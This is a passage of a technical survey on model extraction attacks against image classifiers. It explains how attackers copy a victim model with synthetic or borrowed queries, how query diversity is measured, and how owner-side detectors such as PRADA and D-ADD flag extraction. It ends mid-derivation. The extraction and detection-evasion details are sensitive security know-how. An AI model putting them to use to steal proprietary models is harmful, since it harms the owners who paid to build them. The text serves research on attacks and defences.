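# Diversity of Synthetic Query Sets in Model Extraction Attacks

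## How a classifier is copied by querying it

In a model extraction attack, an attacker tries to copy a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on its outputs. The target is usually a classifier, which assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many companies sell access to classifiers over the internet. A customer uploads an image and gets a prediction back, while the parameters and training data stay on the company's servers. The attacker is one of these customers. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the copy is called the clone model, also known as a surrogate, substitute, student or extracted model.

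*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) identifies theft and reconnaissance as attackers' two broad motives. A thief wants to use a model that somebody else paid to train, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy to practise on, for instance to find inputs that the victim model will misclassify.

Query diversity matters mainly in what Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call substitute model training, where the attacker sees only a model's inputs and outputs and trains a copy on them. Their *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* also covers attacks that recover a model's parameters from its power consumption or timing.

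An attacker can query the classifier with suitable photographs or, if they have none, generate synthetic inputs. Researchers have repeatedly claimed that these synthetic inputs must be varied for the clone model to perform well. Most of the evidence for and against that claim comes from small image classifiers, often with ten classes and 32×32-pixel images.

### The attack loop

The attacker picks or makes a batch of inputs, sends them to the victim model, records each answer, and trains the clone model on the resulting pairs. The training is ordinary supervised learning with the victim model in place of a human annotator. For each pair, the attacker computes a loss, commonly the cross-entropy −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ, where yₖ is the victim's probability for class k and ŷₖ is the clone's, and adjusts the clone's parameters to reduce it. A non-adaptive attack does all this once. In an adaptive attack,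 the attacker repeats these steps, using the answers so far or the current state of the clone to decide what to send next.

The query set is all the inputs sent during an attack, and the query budget is the number the attacker can send. Fees, rate limits and the risk of detection restrict the budget. Image-recognition services charged one to two dollars per thousand queries in 2018, so an attack with ten million queries would have cost $10,000 to $20,000.

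How much an attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the victim's answer. A soft label is the victim's full list of class probabilities, and a hard label is its top class alone. A soft label of 0.70 cat, 0.25 dog and 0.05 everything else gives information about how near the image lies to the decision boundary between cats and dogs (the set of inputs at which the top class changes), which the hard label "cat" does not. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 attacks on image classifiers and found that soft labels produced better clones in every paper that tested both kinds.

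Attackers also differ in the data they start with. The strongest attackers have some of the victim's training images or other images from the same task. Others rely on proxy data, meaning real or synthetic data from another task. A data-free attack uses no real data from the victim's task, but it can still depend on real data indirectly. Oliynyk and colleagues, for example, call their attack data-free although its inputs come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large collection of real images.

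### Three yardsticks of success

Accuracy is the share of real test inputs that the clone model classifies correctly. For n test inputs xᵢ with true classes yᵢ and a clone f̂, it is (1/n) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where 1[·] is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, replaces the true class with the victim's prediction f(xᵢ), giving (1/n) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]. When the victim misclassifies an input, a clone that repeats the mistake gains agreement but loses accuracy. A thief may therefore prefer accuracy, while an attacker doing reconnaissance has more use for agreement.

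Better queries cannot raise agreement to 100%, because some of the disagreement comes from randomness in training. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the exact details of the victim's training set-up on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Agreement on test images still reached only about 93.4%, because the two networks started from different random parameters and saw the training batches in different random orders. On images of uniformly random pixels, agreement was about 60%. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

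The remaining measure is the transfer rate of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. An attacker can build these examples on the clone, whose parameters can be inspected, and then count the share that also fool the victim. A more accurate clone does not necessarily have a higher transfer rate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) copied a classifier of German traffic signs several times. Adversarial examples from a clone with 60% accuracy fooled the victim about as often as, or more often than, those from two clones with 71% accuracy. The comparison covers only three clones, but it is enough reason not to treat a high transfer rate as proof of a good copy.

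### From solving equations to inventing images

Early attacks required little thought about which inputs to send. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that simple models can be extracted by solving equations. Logistic regression, a standard two-class model, multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability, f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). An attacker who sees the probability can invert σ to get w·x + β = σ⁻¹(f(x)), a linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns w and β. So d + 1 queries recover the whole model, provided no equation follows from the others. Random inputs meet that condition almost surely. Across the paper's two-class datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average, and the copies matched the original models on every input tested.

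No such formula exists for a small neural network, so the attacker has to fit the parameters by gradient descent. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a network with 2,225 unknown parameters and reached 99.96% agreement on test data with 11,125 random queries. When the victim returned only hard labels, their attacks needed up to a hundred times as many queries as equation-solving. The approach failed on large image classifiers in *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), where the clones did no better than chance.

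Papernot and colleagues first queried with Gaussian noise, but the clones failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise does not resemble the images a classifier normally sees. Noise is extremely varied by any pixel-level measure, so this failure is an early sign that the kind of variety matters. They then started from a few realistic seed images and grew the set. After each round of training, they computed the clone's Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how each output responds to each pixel. For every image x in the set, they took the row for the victim's label, kept only the signs, and added a new image x + λ·sgn(J[label]), with a step λ of 0.1. The step moves the image in a direction in which the clone's output is changing, where more labels should help most. The set doubles every round, so to limit queries they also tried extending only a random sample of the images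 in later rounds.

They tested the method on a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned hard labels. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and growing the set to 6,400, they obtained a clone with 67% accuracy. Starting from 150 images from MNIST, a standard digit collection, they reached 81%. Their aim was to fool the victim classifier, and adversarial examples built on the two clones did so 79% and 84% of the time, respectively. The method was limited as a way to make accurate copies. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that attacks of this type succeed only on small datasets. Every synthetic image is a slightly altered version of a starting image, and a hundred starting images cover few of the ways photographs can differ.

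Orekondy and colleagues queried with real photographs unrelated to the victim's task instead of synthetic images. Their four victims classified general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of an eye disease. The attacker drew 60,000 images at random from ImageNet or OpenImages, two large public photo collections, recorded the soft labels, and trained a clone. The clones reached between 0.81 and 0.96 of the victim's accuracy. Only 1% of the bird classifier's 200 species appear among ImageNet's classes, yet its clone scored 68.0% against the victim's 76.5%. Hard labels also reduced accuracy here, and on the general-object task the clone reached only 0.76 to 0.84 of its accuracy with soft labels.

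The authors concluded that any large and diverse set of images would work. Their experiments support this only in part, because both collections were large and diverse and the main comparison had no narrow one. Their attack on a commercial face-analysis service came closer to testing the effect of diversity. Clones trained on 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages reached 0.82 of the service's accuracy on both test sets. They generalised better than clones trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits more than twice as large, and the authors credited this to the diversity of the OpenImages pictures. The two sources differ in more than diversity, so the result is suggestive at best.

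They also built an adaptive version, in which a learned policy chose which categories of photographs to send. The policy earned rewards for confident answers from the victim, for images on which the clone still did badly, and for diversity. The diversity reward was meant to stop it from repeatedly sending images of a single class. With unrelated photographs, the rewards brought little or no improvement over random choice. When the pool contained the victim's own training images, the confidence reward alone worked best, and adding the other two made the clone slightly worse.

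*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) states that the Knockoff Nets attack assumes the victim returns complete probabilities and the attacker starts with a large public network already trained on other images. Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, though, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks.

### Attacks with no real data

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues still assumed that the attacker could collect public images, but expected progress in generative modelling to remove the need for them. It did, but MAZE and DFME, two attacks that generate all their own query images, need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. Such data-free attacks are now an established part of the field. They account for roughly three in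 ten of the 44 attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated, and Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat data-free and data-based extraction as separate categories.

Nearly all of these attacks rely on a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. New numbers give a new image. The best-known way to train a generator is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs it with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The two networks train in alternation, and if training succeeds, the generated images come to resemble the photographs. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real.

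A data-free attacker has no real photographs from the task to show a discriminator, so the training signal has to come from the models' answers. *D-ADD* (2025) describes rewarding the generator either for images that get a confident prediction or for images on which the victim and clone disagree. Neither reward requires the generator to cover every class. The generator could score well on either one for a while by repeating a single image with small changes, so many attacks add another term for diversity.

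### The test datasets

Researchers try these attacks on a small stock of public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects and scenes | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 73,257 training, 26,032 test |
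| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces with 40 yes/no attributes | Depends on the attributes chosen | 178 × 218 in the aligned version, colour | About 200,000 |
| 10 Monkey Species | Photographs of monkeys | 10 | Mostly 400 × 300 or larger, colour | About 1,400 |

The accuracy of the same attack can vary widely with the dataset and the number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues let an attacker label 250 real training images by querying the victim and train a clone on those alone. The clone reached 79% accuracy on SVHN and 53% on CIFAR-10, although the victims reached 97% and 96%. With 4,000 queries, the clone's accuracy rose to 94% and 87%. When the attacker could also use the remaining training images, without labels, through a method for learning from partly labelled data, 250 queries were enough for 88% on CIFAR-10.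 A data-free attacker uses many of its millions of queries to learn what the images look like, which this attacker already knew.

### Why the choice of queries matters

There are far too many possible inputs for an attacker to send them all. Papernot and colleagues calculate that an input with M components, each taking one of K values, has Kᴹ versions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 components with 256 values each, which makes 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. Ten million (10⁷) queries would cover a negligible fraction of them. Almost all of these images are also noise, and the MetaMind experiments showed that a clone learns little from noise.

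The attacker trains the clone model on the victim's answers to a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the clone has to extrapolate to the rest. Zhao and colleagues define the attacker's task as choosing, from all query sets Q with at most B members, the one that maximises I(Q; M), the information that the answers give about the victim model M. They list active learning, reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms among the ways to search for this set. Nobody can compute I(Q; M) before sending the queries, so attackers need a substitute that they can calculate as they go. The diversity of the query set is one of the most popular.

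## How the diversity of a query set is measured

Researchers use "diversity" for at least two properties of a query set: how well it covers the victim's classes, and how much its images differ from one another. Photographs of a thousand different dogs vary a great deal, but a CIFAR-10 classifier would put nearly all of them in one class. A set of ten photographs, one per class, covers every class but has no variety within any of them. Because a query set can be diverse by one measure and repetitive by another, any claim that diversity helps depends on which measure is used.

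### Class entropy

Entropy describes how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, define the diversity of a query set as the entropy of the average class prediction, or class entropy for short. To calculate it, take the classifier's probability pᵢₖ that query i belongs to class k, and average over all N queries:

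aₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢₖ

Then compute the entropy of these averages:

H(a) = −Σₖ aₖ log aₖ

Class entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when the classifier puts every query in the same class with complete confidence. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have the same average probability, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.303 for ten classes. The exponential of class entropy is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of classes. For example, predictions divided evenly among three classes have an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and e^1.10 ≈ 3.

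Liu, Wen and colleagues calculated class entropy for six query sets, using a victim model trained on CIFAR-10. The last column below converts their figures.

| Query set | Class entropy (nats) | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.16 | 8.7 |
| Images from their own generator | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| SVHN images | 1.10 | 3.0 |
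| CelebA images | 1.05 | 2.9 |

Clones trained on the higher-entropy sets were generally more accurate. CelebA comes last, although it consists of real photographs of many different people. A classifier of animals and vehicles has no class for faces, and it assigns most of them to a few classes. Class entropy therefore depends on both the images and the classifier, and the same photographs could have close to the maximum entropy on a victim model that classifies faces.

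The figures in the table come from the victim's predictions. While training their generator, the authors use the clone's predictions instead, because they have no access to the victim's internals. They also average over batches of images (256 by default) rather than over the whole query set, which can change the result completely. If a generator produced ten batches of equal size, each containing only images confidently classified as one class, and the class differed for each batch, class entropy would be 0 in every batch and 2.303 over all ten.

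Liu, Wen and colleagues also tried two variants of class entropy. The average entropy per query, (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ), takes the entropy of each prediction before averaging rather than after. It is high when the classifier is unsure about individual images, whether or not those images differ. The entropy of the counted top classes replaces each prediction with its top class before averaging, so aₖ becomes the share of queries assigned to class k. An attacker can calculate it from hard labels, but it ignores confidence. If every query gets 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, class entropy is 0.69, or about two effective classes, while the entropy of the counted top classes is 0 because every query counts as a cat. All three versions worked as training objectives, and class entropy worked best.

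Some researchers show how many images fall into each class. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated 10,000 images with their own attack, SCME, and 10,000 with an earlier one, EBFA, and had a CIFAR-10 classifier label them. Most of the EBFA images were labelled "deer", while the SCME images spread more evenly over the ten classes.

### What class entropy leaves out

A high class entropy can come from queries that belong clearly to different classes or from queries that belong clearly to none. To separate the two, compare each prediction pᵢ with the average prediction a by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(pᵢ‖a) = Σₖ pᵢₖ log(pᵢₖ/aₖ). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Its mean over the query set is

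(1/N) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ − (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ log aₖ.

On the right-hand side, the part with log pᵢₖ is minus the average entropy per query. In the part with log aₖ, the logarithm is the same for every query, so averaging over i turns pᵢₖ into aₖ and leaves −Σₖ aₖ log aₖ, which is the class entropy. Rearranging gives

H(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/N) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖a).

Class entropy is therefore the average ambiguity of the queries plus the average difference between each prediction and the mean prediction. Three sets of ten queries to a ten-class victim model illustrate these two parts.

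| Ten queries | Class entropy | Average entropy per query | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confident image of each class | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Ten copies of one wholly ambiguous image | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 |
| Ten confident images of one class | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ambiguous case, the attacker sends the same image ten times and the victim gives every class a probability of 0.1 each time, so the average for every class is also 0.1 and the score is perfect. The ten images of one class score 0 however different they look. The totals that Liu, Wen and colleagues report for their six query sets do not separate ambiguity from differences between images, so either could account for much of their generator's 1.95.

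Reporting the mean KL divergence alone would expose the ten ambiguous copies. Researchers already evaluate image generators with its exponential, the Inception Score, calculated using a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the mean KL divergence equals the mutual information between image and class, which is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the class. For K classes, the score lies between 1 and K (*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, 2020), so the mean KL divergence lies between 0 and ln K.

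Neither quantity penalises repetition. Suppose an attacker picks one image per class that the victim classifies confidently, and sends only those ten images over and over. The class entropy is 2.303, and the KL divergence accounts for all of it. If the victim always gives the same answer to the same image, the attacker learns nothing after the first ten queries. Barratt and Sharma construct a similar case in one dimension. Their data come in equal parts from two bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and the generator with the highest possible score outputs only −∞ and +∞, each half the time. The real data score lower because points between the two centres are ambiguous.

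The score also depends on the classifier used to compute it. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with three versions of the Inception network and got 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2, although the networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged only from 75.6% to 77.7%. If fully trained networks of similar accuracy differ this much, a half-trained clone is likely to be even less reliable, and its score for a fixed set of images will change as it trains.

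### Distances between the inputs

Class predictions give little information about how much two images of the same class differ, so some researchers measure distances between the inputs. The simplest distance compares images pixel by pixel, but it rates noise images as highly diverse. Two colour images of 32 × 32 independent random pixels, with values uniform between 0 and 1, are about √(3,072/6) = 22.6 apart, although a person could hardly tell them apart. The CIFAR-10 victim in the table above treated noise images as if they came from about three classes. Liu, Wen and colleagues also drew heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each prediction, and the maps for different noise images had almost the same pattern.

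Distances in feature space avoid part of this problem. Before a network assigns a class to an image, it turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and images that the network treats alike have similar features. A direct measure of diversity within class c is the average distance ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over the nc(nc − 1)/2 pairs of queries in that class, where nc is the number of queries in the class and zᵢ is the feature vector of query i. The attacker normally can't access the victim's features, but can take features from the clone or from a public network trained on other images.

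Liu, Zhang and colleagues use the clone's features in a quantity that they call intra-class diversity loss:

log Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Here sim is a similarity function, such as the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and a low loss indicates high diversity. In a batch of 256 images, the loss is 12.09 if all the vectors point the same way and 11.09 if every pair is at right angles. Despite its name, the loss covers all pairs in the batch, including those from different classes. A generator could lower it by making cat images less similar to lorry images while the cat images stayed similar to each other, so a low loss is weak evidence of diversity within classes.

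Measures of dispersion describe how a whole set of points occupies the space. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, proposed three. They studied two-class classifiers, including filters for spam and network intrusions, and measured the malicious samples that a classifier accepted, not the queries that train a clone. The formulas apply to any set of points, though:

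- Deviation is the square root of Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ‖²/(n − 1), where μ is the mean of the n points. It gives the typical distance from the centre.
- KNN-dist is the average distance from a point to its K nearest neighbours, with K = 5 in their experiments.
- MST-dist is the average length of a link in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points into one network.

They compared the three on artificial sets of 100 points in two dimensions.

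| Arrangement of the points | Deviation | KNN-dist | MST-dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.228 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Small overall spread | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Closely packed, with a wide overall spread | 0.218 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Separate clusters across the space | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.063 |

Deviation is nearly the same for the scattered points and for the separate clusters, and a few outliers can inflate it. KNN-dist reflects the clustering but depends only on each point's nearest neighbors, so it is 0.017 for both clustered arrangements. MST-dist differs between the two because the tree has to connect all the clusters, so it includes the distances between them.

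These measures also work for the ten images on which class entropy failed. Suppose the attacker sends each image 1,000 times. Every query then has exact copies as its nearest neighbours, so KNN-dist is 0. Only nine of the spanning tree's 9,999 links have nonzero length, so MST-dist is close to 0. Deviation, however, stays high. But KNN-dist and MST-dist both shrink as more points fill the same region, so they are only comparable between query sets of equal size. An attack with 20 million queries would look less diverse than one with 20,000 from the same generator.

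The Vendi Score is easier to interpret as a number of distinct queries. It is a general measure, which *SynAE* (2026) applies to synthetic data for testing AI agents. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of m items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. The score is exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ), where λ₁, …, λₘ are the eigenvalues of the table divided by m. It ranges from 1 when all items are identical to m when all are unrelated. For ten unrelated images sent 1,000 times each, ten eigenvalues equal 0.1, the rest are 0, and the score is 10. A poor similarity function can make the score misleading. With pixel similarity, noise could again score as highly diverse.

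### Class coverage

When the query budget is very small, an attacker may only want to know whether every class has appeared. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, attacked classifiers whose inputs are the nodes of a graph, such as researchers linked by joint papers. They had a pool of real nodes but could query only 5 to 500 of them. For one dataset, they plotted the fraction of classes picked at least once against the number of queries, averaged over 100 runs. At small budgets, their method's queries covered more classes than random ones, and both covered every class as the budget grew.

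Coverage quickly becomes less useful as a measure of diversity as the number of queries grows. If K classes are equally common, q random queries cover an expected fraction 1 − (1 − 1/K)^q of them. For ten classes, that is 65% after ten queries and 99.5% after fifty. A data-free attack that sends millions of queries would score 100% unless its generator never produced one of the classes. Coverage also counts a class with one query as much as a class with a million.

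### t-SNE plots

Many papers support a claim of diversity with a plot, usually made with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions. t-SNE turns the distances between the original points into probabilities that one point is a neighbour of another, does the same for the points in the plot, and moves the plotted points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

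Liu, Wen and colleagues plotted the victim's features for 512 generated images from each of several attacks. In their plots, noise images appeared as outliers relative to the victim's training data, and images from their own generator lay closer to it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues plotted real CIFAR-10 images, EBFA images and images from their own attack, SCME, in three separate panels. They concluded that the SCME images had more within-class diversity than the EBFA images.

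The plots are weak evidence for either conclusion. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also come from data whose clusters barely separate, because t-SNE gives the same result when every distance is multiplied by a constant or a constant is added to every squared distance. If every distance in one query set were ten times as large as in another, the two sets would produce identical plots, so separate panels cannot show which attack has the wider spread.

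The plots are also unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by about 1% at most, and got very different plots. They also prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A plot therefore cannot show how far noise lies from the training data. According to *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), the best t-SNE solution can also put many points at essentially the same place when they are roughly equidistant in different directions. A highly varied query set could then look like mode collapse.

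Bergam and colleagues review earlier theoretical work establishing that t-SNE displays round, well-separated clusters as clusters. A t-SNE plot can therefore suggest groupings worth checking, but the check has to use distances in the original feature space.

### Closeness to the decision boundary

Papers on query diversity sometimes report how close the queries are to the victim's decision boundary, which is a different quantity from diversity. Liu, Zhang and colleagues define the boundary value of a set as the sum, over its queries, of the victim's highest class probability minus its second highest. An image with 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog adds 0.02, and an image classified with near certainty adds almost 1. A low total means the victim's top two probabilities are close on many of the queries.

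They calculated it for 10,000 images from each attack, with and without Mixup, which replaces each image with a weighted average of two generated images.

| Attack | Boundary value | Average per query |
|---|---|---|
| EBFA without Mixup | 9,150.9 | 0.915 |
| EBFA with Mixup | 9,010.6 | 0.901 |
| SCME without Mixup | 9,469.7 | 0.947 |
| SCME with Mixup | 8,717.2 | 0.872 |

The authors conclude that Mixup helps SCME produce queries close to the boundary. Mixup lowers the total, but an average gap of 0.872 means the victim still gives its top class a probability of at least 0.87 on average, so most of the queries are probably not close to the boundary.

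The boundary value, like the average entropy per query, describes the ambiguity of single queries rather than the diversity of the set. Ten thousand copies of one image on the boundary would have a boundary value of 0 and no diversity, while a balanced set of varied photographs that the model classifies confidently would come close to the maximum of 10,000. The two measures differ because the boundary value uses only the top two probabilities. It is 0 for an even split between two classes and for an even split among ten, while entropy is 0.69 and 2.303 respectively.

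### What the model's owner can compute

The victim model's owner receives the same queries and knows more about them than the attacker does: which client sent each one, what features the model computed for it, and what the training data looked like. Several defences use this information to detect whether a client is extracting the model.

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) examine the distances between a client's queries. For each new query, their system finds the victim's top class and the distance to the nearest earlier query kept for that class. This measure resembles KNN-dist with a single neighbour, restricted to one class. To save memory and time, the system keeps a new query for later comparison only if this distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the mean of the nearest-neighbour distances among the queries already kept, minus one standard deviation.

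The detector then tests how close the collected distances are to a normal distribution. Distances between random points in a bounded space almost follow one, and the test is based on the expectation that ordinary clients' distances do too. An attacker who makes new images by moving old ones a fixed step produces many distances of nearly the same size, which appear as spikes in the distribution. Once the system has more than 100 distances, it discards those over three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the values are far from normal. If W falls below a threshold δ, the system raises an alarm.

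The authors tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran two published attacks and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR, and simulated 30 honest clients with about 6,000 queries each. The table gives the number of queries before the alarm, with the false-alarm rate in the last row.

| Attack | MNIST, δ = 0.95 | MNIST, δ = 0.96 | GTSRB, δ = 0.87 | GTSRB, δ = 0.90 | GTSRB, δ = 0.94 |
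|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 120 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 140 | 130 | Missed | Missed | 440 |
| COLOR | Not tested | Not tested | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 5,560 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False alarms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from natural or random inputs to constructed ones. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues' attack made that switch after 100 queries, and the alarm followed 20 queries later. The 0.1% false-alarm rate for GTSRB at δ = 0.94 excludes one kind of honest client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Such pictures lie close together and set off many false alarms at that threshold.

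W depends on the shape of the distribution of distances and not on their size, so it does not measure diversity. It is also less informative when the attacker sends ordinary photographs from another dataset, as in the Knockoff Nets attack. *D-ADD* presents an alternative for that situation, which compares each account's recent queries with the victim's training data. For every class, the owner stores the mean μʳ and covariance matrix Σʳ of the training images' features. (A covariance matrix records how widely the features vary and how they vary together.) The system also keeps a window of each account's latest queries, typically 16 or 32, sorts them by predicted class, and computes the same statistics, μᵃ and Σᵃ. The discrepancy for a class is the squared Fréchet distance:

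d = ‖μʳ − μᵃ‖² + tr[Σʳ + Σᵃ − 2(ΣʳΣᵃ)^½]

The account's score is the average of d over the classes in the window, weighted by the number of queries in each. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system returns random labels. The covariance term makes within-class diversity part of the score. If an account sends near-copies of one image per class, Σᵃ is close to zero and the term approaches tr(Σʳ), the full spread of the training images. Too much spread also raises the score, because the score measures how much the queries differ from the training data. With 16 queries and ten classes, however, a class has fewer than two queries on average, too few to estimate spread, so detection at that window size probably depends mostly on the means.

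*D-ADD* compares the two detectors on photographs from unrelated datasets. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, which give the chance that a detector rates a random attack query as more suspicious than a random honest one (50% for guessing).

| Victim's data | Attacker's images | Distance test | Comparison with training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 63.0% | 100% |
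| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 50.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 98.8% |
| Flower-17 | Indoor-67 | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, 4.8% of attack queries passed on CIFAR-100 and at most 0.03% on the other four datasets. The honest clients in this test sent test images from the victim's own dataset, which makes them unusually easy to recognise. In a harder test, they sent digits or photographs from a different source, sometimes from only three classes. The area stayed at 98.9% or higher, and between 2% and 6% of attack queries passed. A simplified version that pooled all the classes did badly when honest clients used only a few of them. Class entropy would detect attacks poorly for the same reason, because an honest client who sends only cat images scores close to 0.

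The full defence also worked against attacks that used generated images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the clone's accuracy from 91.1% to 10.5% for DFME and from 89.0% to 10.2% for DFMS, another data-free attack. This is roughly what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. The victim's accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point on every dataset. Both detectors depend on grouping related queries, and *FlowGuard* (2026) notes that the distance test cannot detect an attack until enough queries have arrived from one identity.

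### The measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class entropy | Soft labels from the victim or clone | Balance of the average prediction | Ambiguity of single queries, repetition, variety within a class |
| Average entropy per query | Soft labels from the victim or clone | Ambiguity of single queries | Any difference between queries |
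| Entropy of the counted top classes | Hard labels from the victim or clone | Balance of the top classes | Confidence, repetition, variety within a class |
| Mean KL divergence | Soft labels from the victim or clone | Confident predictions spread over the classes | Repetition, variety within a class |
| Within-class feature distance | A feature extractor, and class labels from the victim or clone | Differences between images of one class | Balance between classes |
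| Deviation | Inputs or their features | Overall spread | Clustering, repetition |
| KNN-dist | Inputs or their features | Local spacing, near-copies | Gaps between clusters |
| MST-dist | Inputs or their features | Spacing within and between clusters | Balance between classes |
| Vendi Score | A similarity function, often on features | Effective number of distinct queries | Differences that the similarity function ignores |
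| Class coverage | Hard labels from the victim | Whether each class appears at all | Balance, and everything after full coverage |
| t-SNE plot | Inputs or their features | Possible groupings | Amount of spread, distance of outliers |
| Boundary value | Soft labels from the victim | Hesitation between the top two classes | Diversity of any kind |
| Shapiro–Wilk test on query distances | Each client's queries and the victim's top classes | Artificially regular spacing | Amount of spread, many sets of unrelated photographs |
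| Fréchet distance to the training data | Each account's queries, the victim's features and its training data | Differences from the training data in position and spread | Diversity apart from similarity to the training data |

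## Why varied queries should help, and when they should not

The main theoretical argument for varied queries is about coverage. A clone that has learned the victim's answer for one image will probably do well on similar images, so the attacker wants a query close to every image the clone will later classify. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) turned this idea into an error bound for active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to get labels for because each label costs money.

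### The coverage bound

Let f be the victim model and f̂ the clone, both returning soft labels, and let ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ be the clone's error at an input x. A simple form of the bound needs two assumptions:

- Moving an input by a distance t changes the victim's soft label by at most λt and the clone's by at most μt.
- Every real input lies within a distance d of some query.

For a real input x with nearest query q, the triangle inequality gives

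‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f̂(x) − f̂(q)‖ + ‖f̂(q) − f(q)‖ + ‖f(q) − f(x)‖.

The first term on the right is at most μd and the last is at most λd, so

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f̂(q) − f(q)‖ + (λ + μ)d.

The clone's error on a real input is therefore at most its error on the nearest query plus a term that grows with d.

Sener and Savarese's theorem also allows for noisy labels. It assumes that the learner has zero loss on the labelled points, that the loss never exceeds L and changes with the input at a rate of at most λₗ, and that the probability of each of the C classes changes at a rate of at most λₚ. Moving from a labelled point to an unlabelled one within distance d then adds at most dλₗ to the loss directly, and at most dλₚLC through the change in class probabilities. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss over n data points is at most

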